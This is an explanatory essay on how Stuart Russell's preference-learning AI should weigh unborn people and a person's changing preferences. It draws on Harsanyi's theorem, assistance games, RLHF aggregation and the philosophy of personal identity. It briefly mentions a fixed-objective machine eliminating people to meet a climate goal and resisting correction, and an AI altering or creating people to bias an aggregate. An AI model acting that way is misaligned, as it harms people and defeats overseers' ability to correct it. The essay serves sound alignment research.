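# How a machine that serves human preferences should weigh future people and one person's changing selves

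## What a preference-based machine is asked to do, and the two questions it leaves open

A preference-based machine has the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, which it does not know at the start and has to learn. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed building machines this way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The proposal leaves open how the machine should count people who are not yet born, and which preferences it should follow when one person's preferences change. Both questions involve preferences held at different times, and the machine's own choices help determine who will exist and what they will want.

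Russell offers the design as a replacement for what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he notes that AI shares this model with control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. But people can seldom write down everything they care about. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell gives the example of a machine that must prevent climate change and does so by getting rid of the people who cause it. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist correction, since correction would interfere with the objective.

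### Three principles and two films

The replacement is based on three principles, which Russell intends as a guide for researchers, not as laws for a machine to obey.

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realize human preferences as far as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

The single objective leaves the machine with no interest of its own, not even in its survival. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Linking preferences to behavior ties them to something observable. Russell argues that it makes little sense to say a person has a preference if it would affect none of their choices, actual or hypothetical.

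Russell uses the word "preference" broadly. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead, in so much detail that watching it is like living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you have no preference between them. A preference in this sense is a ranking of whole possible futures. It covers everything the person cares about, however distant, including what happens to other people. A school leaver whom a survey asks to pick between "librarian" and "coal miner" is picking between labels, so her answer is only indirect evidence of which life she would choose after seeing both films. Russell admits that nobody could make the films. He claims only that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives. For avoiding catastrophe, he needs only the weaker assumption that people can recognize a catastrophic future when someone spells it out.

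But the test needs a viewer, and that viewer judges by the preferences they have now. People who do not exist cannot watch the film, and someone who lives through the years it shows may end up with different preferences from those they had when they watched it.

None of this requires one set of values for everybody. When Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, suggested that aligning AI runs into the lack of any universal values, Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field plans to install such a set, an exchange Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*. The machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if need be. If an action affects only people who prize community, or only individualists, the machine would serve that group's preference. If it affects both groups, whoever or whatever decides has to make a trade-off. This step, called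 aggregation, combines several preferences into one ranking on which a machine can act. Russell starts by treating everyone equally and adding up their preferences, an approach supported by a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi.

### Preferences as numbers

Adding up preferences requires numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred prospect is the one with the higher expected number (each outcome's number times its probability, summed). In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of such a function. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

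Russell once asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a guaranteed ten million. They said about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning a billion has a utility of 1, then ten million has a utility of about 0.5 for them, although it is only a hundredth of the money. A 1 percent chance of a billion has an expected utility of 0.01, so they would choose the guaranteed ten million instead, even though the average payout is the same.

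For choices that play out over time, modelers often assume stationarity, which means that if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer the first future to the second, you still prefer it after that event has happened. Under this assumption, the utility of a sequence of events is a sum of rewards, one per event, possibly with a discount factor, a number below one that reduces a reward's weight for each period of delay. Russell notes that stationarity also rules out any change in a person's preferences over time. The most common way of writing a utility function for a life therefore excludes one of the two open questions, how to weigh a person's changing selves.

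### The assistance game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors formulated the idea mathematically as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on what both of them do and on a parameter, θ, that represents the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it observes the person's actions. The person can anticipate this and may choose actions partly to teach the machine. Her best strategy therefore depends on the machine's current beliefs, a feature that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes in its formal model.

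Russell illustrates the consequence with a hotel booking. A machine is considering an expensive room for Harriet, the person in most of his examples. As far as it can tell, the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so the average is +10. Dropping the plan is worth 0, so if those were the only two options, the machine should book. But it can also tell Harriet the plan and let her stop it. There is a 40 percent chance that the room's value to her is negative, in which case she stops the booking and the result is 0. Otherwise the booking goes ahead, and the average value is +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, against 10 for booking at once. Deferring is better only because Harriet knows what she wants and the machine is unsure.

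The sum assumes that Harriet will have the same preferences when she sleeps in the room as when she approves it, which is reasonable for a hotel.

The machine's prior is a further weakness. If it assigns zero probability to the preferences a person really has, the machine will never learn them, and it may become steadily more certain of something false. Russell imagines Harriet valuing paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. A machine that assumes a single price cannot represent her preferences, however long it observes her. Russell suggests using a wider set of hypotheses, and researchers have made progress on this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But a wider set alone does not determine how to act on a preference that varies. A machine that had learned both of Harriet's prices would still have to decide which one applies to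 a box of paperclips ordered on Friday for use on Saturday.

### One person at several times

A self here means one person at one time, with the preferences that person has then. Harriet at forty, healthy and writing instructions for her end-of-life care, is one self, and Harriet at seventy, seriously ill and subject to those instructions, is another.

Preferences can shift between selves in two ways. In a preference update, a person learns more about preferences she already had. Russell had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage, and he did not know whether he would like it. If he tries it and loves it, he has learned something about his existing preferences. In a preference change, the preferences themselves become different. Russell's extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. In the example of the films, an update helps the viewer find the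 right answer, while a change alters what that answer is.

An update poses no problem in principle, because the machine should serve the better-informed preference. It can even help a person discover a preference. Russell imagines a machine that detects a genetic dislike of durian before the person has tasted it. Only a change in the preferences themselves raises the question of which self's preference should count. In practice, updates and changes are hard to tell apart. A patient who once said she would never accept a ventilator, and now wants one, may have discovered what she always valued, or she may have come to value other things. The machine relies on her behavior as evidence, and that behavior could be the same in both cases.

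### The two open questions

Russell raises the question about future people on page 174 of *Human Compatible*, just after adopting equal treatment as the simple approach. He writes that this approach needs many caveats, and that perhaps the most important concerns "the possibly vast number of people not yet born" and how a machine should take their preferences into account. Apart from their number, people who don't exist have done nothing for a machine to observe, so a machine that relies on behavior as its source of evidence has no direct evidence of their preferences. Many large decisions also affect which people, and how many, come to exist. Russell returns to population size later in the book and suspects that the theory is missing some basic axioms.

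Russell raises the question about changing selves on page 242. "It's not clear which preferences should hold sway when making a decision," he writes, those Harriet has when she decides or those she will have during and after the events that follow. He calls this a real dilemma in medicine, where people's views about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, and he sets aside cases in which the illness has impaired their minds. Harriet's present preferences are a poor guide here. If she prefers A to B, and an experience would make her prefer B, then judged by her present preferences the experience leads her to choose the wrong thing, and she has no obvious reason to undergo it. If asked now whether her later preferences should prevail, she will tend to say no. Russell tentatively suggests getting around this by learning people's meta-preferences,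 their preferences about how their own preferences may change.

One page earlier, Russell seems to have settled both questions. He observes that attitudes shift over the centuries and that few people today would want machines to enforce the tastes of second-century Rome. He thinks the three principles handle this naturally because they direct machines to follow "the current preferences of current humans" and to keep learning as those preferences change. Read literally, the rule gives the unborn no say of their own and favors the self who exists when the decision is made.

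That is tolerable for decisions people can revisit. A machine that cooks for Harriet can follow her tastes as they change. The rule is a problem when a choice outlasts the preferences behind it, because by the time the machine has learned the new ones, it can no longer act on them. Russell's partial reply is that current preferences can be about any point in the future, however distant, so they can include concern for one's grandchildren and one's own old age. Unborn people and later selves would then count for as much as people now care about them, which may be a lot or very little.

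Russell's *Human Compatible* calls the plasticity of human preferences, or how easily experience reshapes them, "a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI", meaning AI whose benefit to people one could prove mathematically. In the 2024 talk he reported some progress on understanding plasticity but still ranked it among the major philosophical problems. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* records that when Russell spoke at the Institute for Ethics in AI in Oxford on 27 February 2025, he asked how AI systems should weight the preferences of future generations, and whether they should respect preferences that other people have manipulated for their own benefit.

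The newest mathematical results address only part of the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Russell, studies a person and a machine who play the same game over many rounds, where the person's preference may differ from one round to the next. Given enough rounds, its algorithms earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This result assumes that all the preferences are fixed before play begins, so nothing the machine does can influence them. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits to learning how to help when later preferences may depend on earlier rounds. That proof assumes an adversary picks the preferences, which is a harsher test than a person whose tastes drift, so it does not show that a machine must fail such a person.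 Just as important here, each round's payoff depends only on that round's actions and preference, so no action has consequences that a later self must live with, and the dilemma on page 242 cannot arise.

Suppose a regional government asks a preference-based machine whether to flood a river valley for a reservoir that will last a hundred years. Ana, who is thirty and lives nearby, wants cheap electricity and doesn't care about the river, and most of her neighbors agree with her. At sixty she may have taken up walking and regret the loss of the valley, or she may have learned to sail on the reservoir and be unwilling to give it up. Which of these happens could depend on what the machine recommends. In eighty years, nearly everyone it consulted will be dead. Because the construction work will have brought in people who met their partners there, the families living beside the reservoir will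 not be the ones who would have lived beside the river, and either group might well be content with the place it grew up in. A machine that follows the current preferences of current humans recommends the dam. To give weight to Ana at sixty, or to the people living there in eighty years, it would first have to settle which Ana and which people to consider, but its own recommendation helps determine which of them will exist.

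## Adding up preferences across people and across one life

Russell's machine adds up people's preferences, and the main argument for doing so is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, it shows that a machine that weighs risks coherently and never goes against a unanimous wish must rank its options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi had in mind people who live at the same time. If the theorem also held for one person's successive selves, or for successive generations, a single formula would cover both questions Russell leaves open, leaving only the weights to choose.

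### Three premises and a weighted sum

*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) states the theorem for lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 percent chance of a dam and a 30 percent chance of no dam. The theorem has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person has a utility function.
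2. The combined ranking, here the machine's, obeys the same axioms and so has a utility function too.
3. The combined ranking satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the machine. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the machine prefers the first.

Now take any utility functions U<sub>1</sub>, …, U<sub>n</sub> that represent the people and any W that represents the machine. There are positive weights a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub> and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

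W(p) = a<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(p) + … + a<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(p) + b.

The proof starts with any two lotteries that are equal in expected utility for each person. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the machine must be too. W can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person an expected utility halfway between the values for the two lotteries, and the same is true for the machine. So when the list of people's expected utilities moves halfway from one point to another, W moves halfway as well, and the same goes for any other fraction. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like that. The second half of the Pareto condition then rules out zero and negative weights. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, adds that the weights are unique, up to a common multiple,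 if for each person there is some choice that matters to that person alone.

Suppose Ana wants cheap electricity from the reservoir and her neighbor Luis fishes in the river. Each plan gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for each person. The dam gives Ana 1 and Luis 0, and leaving the valley alone gives Ana 0 and Luis 1. A small weir satisfies neither and gives each 0.4. With equal weights, the dam and the untouched valley each total 1, and the weir totals 0.8.

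Suppose an official finds this too harsh on the loser and has the machine score each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse. The weir now scores 0.4 and the other two plans score 0. A coin toss between dam and no dam also scores 0, because either result does, so the machine builds the weir. But the toss gives Ana and Luis an expected utility of 0.5 each. Both would rather have the toss, and the machine has overruled them both. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presses this point against anyone who wants to add a separate term for equality to an AI's objective. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is an older proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew and understood more.)

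The weighted sum gives the coin toss a total of 1, the same as building the dam outright, although only the toss gives Luis a chance. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967, and people who share his view usually give up the second premise. A machine can give weight to fair chances in themselves, but then it no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility.

### What the weights measure

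The theorem does not require equal weights. Russell's proposal to treat everyone equally adds an ethical assumption, and even that has no definite meaning until the utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying all of Luis's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the machine's behavior unchanged. Scoring both neighbors from 0 to 1 in the example made the gap between best and worst count the same for each, without any argument for doing so, although Luis may have built his life around the river while Ana only wants a smaller bill.

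Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing between social arrangements with an equal chance of being each person in them, and of having that person's preferences. Someone who chooses by expected utility will rank the arrangements by average utility. But this requires comparing how good each life is for the person living it, given that person's preferences, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can empathize that fully. They write that an imagined observer, Alice, can take on some features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. It is also unclear who is making the judgment once Alice has set aside all her own preferences.

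Amartya Sen questioned whether these utilities are the right thing to add. Russell's students gave ten million dollars a utility of 0.5 and a billion a utility of 1, based on which gambles they would accept. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery would keep the lotteries in the same order but make ten million worth 0.125. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms single out the first scale only because it keeps the expected-value formula. They don't establish that ten million would satisfy the students half as much as a billion would, which matters because utilitarians want to add up something like satisfaction.

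How much damage this does is still in dispute. Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's argument shows only that the utilities might fail to measure strength of preference or welfare, not that they do. Several later sets of axioms would close the gap, but each needs its own defense. Russell's machine is supposed to satisfy preferences, so it may not need a measure of welfare, but it still has to compare how strong Ana's and Luis's preferences are.

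Two further assumptions are easy to overlook because they aren't among the three premises. One is that the same people exist whichever option the machine chooses, and the other is that their preferences stay the same. The LessWrong essay also left both out at first, and its author added them in a note after a reader objected. The author recommends using a fixed population, such as everybody alive now. According to the note, the formula could also run over a changing population, but then people, and possibly the AI, would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to make the total more favorable to themselves.

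### When people disagree about the facts

The probabilities in a lottery are given, so everyone who ranks lotteries uses the same ones. For a dam or a medical treatment, people have to form their own. Leonard Savage's decision theory handles this case by deriving both a utility function and a set of probabilities from a person's preferences. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down in this setting. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the machine all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the Pareto condition holds, and that Alice and Bob rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If Alice and Bob have different utilities, they must assign identical probabilities, which real people seldom do.

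The conflict arises when, for example, Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. If we weight them equally and add their expected utilities, Alice's utility if it rains is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Her interests therefore count nine times as much as his if it rains, and his count nine times as much as hers if it stays dry. A machine with one utility function has to trade her interests against his at the same rate whatever the weather, so no single function can match this sum.

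Critch and Russell (2017) conclude in *Servant of Many Masters* that the rate should be allowed to change. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake has a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0, whatever its color. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Always splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Promising the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights will carry it out. With equal weights, for instance, a split is worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30, whatever color the cake turns out to be.

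Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that such a robot has to follow. The robot judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. If each repeats their forecast for the next day and it rains again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the result for decisions made in sequence and built a simple agent of this kind to see how it behaves.

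Both people would accept this arrangement beforehand. But after two wet days, the machine gives almost no weight to what Bob wants, and forecasting the weather badly seems a poor reason for that. Their agreement also means rather little, since the bet looks good to both of them only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that an advanced AI might estimate probabilities better than anybody else, so the Pareto condition could apply to what people would want if they shared its estimates. Fixed weights would then work again, but the machine would override some wishes that everyone actually has.

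The weights change only with the accuracy of people's forecasts. Each person's utility function stays fixed, so the weights don't account for changes in what someone wants. Critch and Russell also assume that the people know one another's beliefs when they set up the machine. Someone born later has no forecast on record and cannot take the other side of a bet.

### Which assumptions current alignment methods keep

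The usual way of fitting a language model to human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the language model toward responses with high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this method aggregates annotators' preferences. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any response ranks responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

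Unlike Harsanyi's sum, the Borda count measures only how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. Suppose six of ten annotators slightly prefer response A, with a utility gain of 1 each, and the other four strongly prefer response B, with a gain of 5 each. The sum favors B by 20 to 6, but the Borda count favors A. The standard method therefore doesn't need utility scales that are comparable across people. But it treats the annotators as a sample from one population with settled preferences. Each comparison enters the training formula as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, without who judged or when. If an annotator reverses her judgment a year later, her two answers look the same as a disagreement between two people.

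Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come much closer to Harsanyi, whose theorem they cite as their reason for using weighted sums. They represent each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of a decision, and combine the lists with weights that a planner chooses. They summarize everything a deployed system does in another list, its "impact". To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply that person's list by the impact list, entry by entry, and add up the results. A planner can then maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. The researchers tried this on real preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

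This approach restores the sum and the common scale. It also keeps the premises' two unstated assumptions, that the set of people and their lists of numbers are both fixed before the system acts. "Impact" measures how much of what people want they get from the system, but not how the system changes what they want. Leaving out those changes may be harmless in a one-off decision about a kidney, but it would miss much of what matters about the reservoir.

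### Putting selves in the place of people

Mathematically, the "individuals" in Harsanyi's theorem can be anything with a utility function. Mongin and Pivato mention a reading in which the individuals are successive generations and the weights act as discount factors. The individuals could also be Ana at thirty and Ana at sixty. If each of these selves ranks Ana's possible lives coherently, and the machine never chooses a life that both consider worse, it maximizes a weighted sum of the two selves' utilities. As with Ana and Luis, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, but philosophers such as Richard Pettigrew have proposed ways to set them.

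Whether Ana at sixty should have any weight in a decision made thirty years earlier is an ethical question. Most people find it obvious that they should provide for their old age, but much less obvious that they should give up as much for strangers. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, doubted in *The Methods of Ethics* that the two differ so much. If an egoist asks the utilitarian, "Why should I sacrifice my own happiness for the greater happiness of another?", Sidgwick answered, one may also ask the egoist why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one, and why he should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's. The challenge is hardest for anyone who agrees with David Hume that a self is only a connected series of experiences, because they have to explain why one part of the series should care more about a later part than about some other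 series.

Sidgwick thought the egoist relied on a principle that needed as much defense as the utilitarian's, but he didn't conclude that prudence is a mistake. People could therefore restore consistency either by extending their concern for their own future to others or by giving up that concern.

Thomas Nagel took the first way in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If Ana will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome next month, she has a reason to start learning it today, even if she feels no desire to. Nagel argued that she could deny this only by treating the present as more real than other times, when it is only one time among many. Someone unmoved by other people's reasons makes a parallel mistake by treating himself as more real than everyone else. Nagel saw that changing values are a problem for this argument. He described a person who now values risk and strong emotion but expects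 to value security and status in twenty years. That person might regard both sets of values as tastes and provide for both. Or he might be so sure that the later values are worthless that he gives them no weight in deciding what to do now.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), used Sidgwick's question to argue that egoism is an unstable halfway position. Egoists hold that a person's reasons depend on who the person is but not on when the person is acting, and Parfit found no good ground for treating the two differently. He also held that memory, intention, character and desire connect a person to a later self, and that these ties weaken over the decades. It follows that Ana can care less about herself at ninety than about herself at thirty-one without being irrational. It may also follow that harming her distant self is a wrong similar to harming somebody else. Parfit's example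 was a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. On Parfit's view, the boy may not be irrational, but he is doing something morally wrong.

If Parfit is right, some of the reasons for a machine to hesitate when Ana tells it to disregard Luis also apply when she tells it to disregard her sixty-year-old self.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls and Robert Nozick objected to the comparison between lives and societies. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians start from the way one person sensibly accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, then apply the same reasoning to society as if it were one person. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave the example of a visit to the dentist, where the person who suffers is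 the one who later has no toothache. When a government imposes a cost on one citizen to benefit others, the citizen who bears it gets nothing in return. Sidgwick had himself accepted that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental. The philosopher David Brink later used this distinction to answer the parity argument, reasoning that a sacrifice is compensated only when the person who makes it also receives the benefit.

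This objection is weaker against Harsanyi's theorem than against the reasoning Rawls describes, because Harsanyi doesn't infer anything about society from how one person plans a life. His second premise does require the collective ranking to meet the standards of an individual chooser, and a critic can object to that, as Diamond did. But the Pareto condition takes each person's preferences separately.

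Rawls and Nozick also assumed that adding up is unproblematic within a single life, and their examples involve selves who agree. The dentist's patient wants healthy teeth both in the chair and afterward. Suppose instead that Ana pays higher electricity bills from the age of thirty so that she can walk by the river at sixty. The benefit goes to the same woman, but it satisfies a preference she lacks for most of the time she is paying. At thirty, she might well deny that she is being compensated, since nobody is offering her anything she wants. The appeal to compensation is therefore strongest when a person's preferences are stable. It weakens as those preferences change, and Russell's dilemma arises from such changes.

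For contemporaries, though, the objection overstates the difference. If the dam goes ahead, Ana and the others who gain from it can pay Luis for the loss of the river, although someone has to organize the payment, whereas the dentist's patient gets the benefit automatically. Compensation is more limited between distant generations than between living strangers, because it can go in one direction at most. People today can leave a fund for the families who will live beside the reservoir, but those families can't repay people who gave up cheap electricity for their sake and then died.

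### Comparing two people, and one person before and after

To add the utilities of two selves, a machine needs a common scale for them, just as it did for Ana and Luis. Ana's memory doesn't provide one, because at sixty she judges what she remembers by her current tastes. The machine also needs the comparison when she is thirty and has no memory of being sixty.

Harsanyi took up this problem before he published the theorem. The opening sections of *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) deal with how reliably one can compare the utility of different situations before and after a change in taste. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, sets out his general account of comparison for the case of two people. He begins with a concert ticket that he can't use and wants to give to whichever friend would enjoy it most. To choose, he has to compare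 differences, or how much each friend's utility would rise. To find out which friend is worst off, he would have to compare levels. A weighted sum over a fixed group needs only the differences, because adding a constant to one person's utility changes the total for every option by the same amount.

Harsanyi's method relies on the causes of people's tastes. Genes, education and life experience explain why two people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources. If R<sub>i</sub> lists all these causes for person i, and A<sub>i</sub> is the resources i has in situation A, then i's utility is V(A<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>i</sub>), where the function V represents the laws of psychology and is the same for everybody. Someone who knew V could work out how much utility anyone would get from any position. Harsanyi conceded that nobody knows V, and that people's guesses about it are wrong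 most often for those whose background is very different from their own. He thought comparisons of utility between people were fallible but still meaningful.

The formula would work just as well if both lists belonged to one person. Thirty more years of life experience give Ana a new R, and V would compare her at thirty with her at sixty exactly as it compares her with Luis. On this account, comparing two stages of one life is the same problem as comparing two people, and it is easier only insofar as the two lists share more entries. Harsanyi described a case he considered possibly hopeless, in which he didn't enjoy a kind of abstract art and saw no sure way to tell whether its admirers enjoyed it enormously or deceived themselves. Ana at thirty is in much the same position toward her older self, who may come to love that valley.

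Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi's method fails for both kinds of comparison. Suppose your taste for comfort (c) and excitement (e) depends on your age (t), and this function represents it:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Now multiply U by 100/t. At any given age that changes nothing about which combination of comfort and excitement you prefer, so the new function represents your preferences equally well:

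U′ = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

If Ana has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both ages, then, using natural logarithms, U rises from about 3.8 at thirty to 3.9 at sixty, so she seems slightly better off at sixty. U′ falls from about 12.7 to 6.6, so she seems much worse off. Yet both functions imply the same choices at each age. Those choices contain no information about which age is better for her, because age affects her preferences here but isn't one of the things she has preferences about.

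Broome finds the same mistake in the argument from V. V is the same for everyone because it describes how causes produce preferences, but it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes and no overall ranking that everyone shares. He offers himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values and pay than a financial adviser with an adviser's values and pay, and he expects an adviser to prefer the reverse. Broome does not doubt that people can compare how well off two persons are, but he thinks the basis for the comparison must lie outside their preferences. This is a serious problem for a machine whose only objective is to satisfy preferences, because if Broome is right, it cannot use the choices of either of Ana's two selves to put both on one scale.

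### Earlier selves produce later ones

Alice and Bob both exist and like cake before the robot cuts it, and their liking for cake doesn't depend on how the robot cuts it. Living people do influence one another's tastes, through upbringing and advertising for example, so treating their preferences as fixed is still an idealization. But the robot can list the people it serves, and what each of them wants, before it decides anything. It often can't do this for one person over time or for successive generations, because earlier choices help to produce the later selves and the later people, along with their preferences. This is the most important difference between these two cases and Harsanyi's.

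The first problem with changing preferences is that they make the Pareto condition unreliable. Broome illustrates this with a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, who treated one stream of consumption as better for a person than another if it raised her utility at some time and lowered it at none. In Broome's simplified version, a woman's utility at the later time is w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>, where w<sub>1</sub> is the whisky she drank earlier and w<sub>2</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> are the whisky and bread she has now. Drinking more earlier makes whisky matter more to her now. Suppose she now has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread. Her utility is 8 if she drank 1 unit earlier and 12 if she drank 3. If her earlier self was indifferent to the extra drinks, Yaari's condition implies that they were good for her. But dividing the function by w<sub>1</sub> leaves her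 present preferences unchanged, and on the new scale the extra drinks lower her utility from 8 to 4. The supposed benefit therefore depends on which formula is used to represent the same preferences. Broome notes that Yaari avoided this mistake in a later paper, but a machine that applied the Pareto condition to people's successive selves could easily repeat it.

The weighted sum has a similar problem. Suppose that if the valley stays as it is, Ana becomes a walker and the valley is worth 10 to her, and that if the government builds the dam, she becomes a sailor and the reservoir is worth 6. The sum is higher for the valley. Adding 5 to all of the sailor's utilities changes neither her ranking of the options nor the size of any gain or loss, but it makes the sum higher for the dam, 11 to 10. If the walker and the sailor were two people who would both exist whatever happened, the extra 5 would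 count toward both options and make no difference. Here it matters because the choice determines which of the two exists. The machine therefore has to compare levels of utility as well as differences, and Ana's choices at each age don't determine those levels.

Earlier people and selves also have power over later ones, who have none over them. Alice and Bob can bargain before they hand the decision to a robot, and either can refuse terms that are too one-sided. Ana at sixty can't take part in negotiations held thirty years earlier, and neither can the families who will live beside the reservoir. The people present when the machine is built would choose the weights for everyone who comes after them, including their own later selves, and would also influence what those later people and selves will want.

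## Whether the unborn count in their own right or through the concern of the living

Russell points out that living people's preferences can include concern for their descendants. Ana, for example, may have no use for the river herself but want her grandchildren to swim in it. On the indirect view, future people matter only through this concern. The machine adds up the utilities of living people, some of which depend on how later people fare. On the direct view, the machine also counts future people's own preferences, whether or not anyone alive cares about those people.

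### Caring factors

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell models altruism in a world that contains only Alice and Bob. Their intrinsic well-being, w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub>, covers qualities of their own lives such as shelter, warmth and safety. Alice's caring factor, C<sub>AB</sub>, is the weight she gives Bob's well-being relative to her own, and C<sub>BA</sub> is the weight he gives hers.

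U<sub>A</sub> = w<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>AB</sub>w<sub>B</sub>

U<sub>B</sub> = w<sub>B</sub> + C<sub>BA</sub>w<sub>A</sub>

With a factor of 0.5, Alice would give up one unit of well-being if Bob gained more than two. With a factor of zero she is indifferent to him, and with a negative one she enjoys his misfortune. Russell thinks designers may reasonably have the machine disregard preferences of that last kind, as Harsanyi proposed. Adding the two utilities gives

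U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>B</sub> = (1 + C<sub>BA</sub>)w<sub>A</sub> + (1 + C<sub>AB</sub>)w<sub>B</sub>.

Each person's well-being therefore counts once for that person and again for whoever cares about them. If Bob is nicer than Alice, he will typically end up with less well-being than she does. Russell accepts this because, in the model, Bob would resist any transfer from Alice to himself. He suggests that anyone who finds this unrealistic should imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

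If Bob has not been born yet, the indirect view drops U<sub>B</sub> from the sum and keeps only Alice's concern, C<sub>AB</sub>w<sub>B</sub>. That concern is for Bob's well-being, which is narrower than his preferences. Ana can support the dam because she wants her grandchildren to be warm and safe, without giving any weight to a wish they may have for a free-flowing river. Russell considers letting Alice care about Bob's overall utility instead, but then her utility depends on his, which depends on hers, and the equations become circular.

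### Ten living people and a thousand later ones

Suppose ten people live on an island and can ration its groundwater. Rationing would lower each of the ten's well-being by 1 unit and raise the well-being of each of 1,000 future islanders by 1 unit. Assume that the same thousand people will live there either way, which real policies seldom guarantee, and that the ten care equally about each of them. To keep the sums short, assume also that the ten don't care about one another and that the future islanders care only about themselves.

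With a caring factor of 0.001, rationing changes each living person's utility by −1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 0. With a factor of 0.01, the change is −1 + 10 = 9. The table shows the total effect of rationing under each way of counting.

| What the machine adds up | Caring factor 0.001 | Caring factor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people's utilities only (indirect) | 0: indifferent | +90: ration |
| Everyone's own well-being, once each (direct) | +990: ration | +990: ration |
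| Everyone's utilities, including concern for others (both) | +1,000: ration | +1,090: ration |

On the indirect view, the decision depends entirely on the factor, which is hard to measure. If it were 0.0005, each living person would lose half a unit overall, and the machine would let the water run out even though future people would gain a hundred times what the living would give up.

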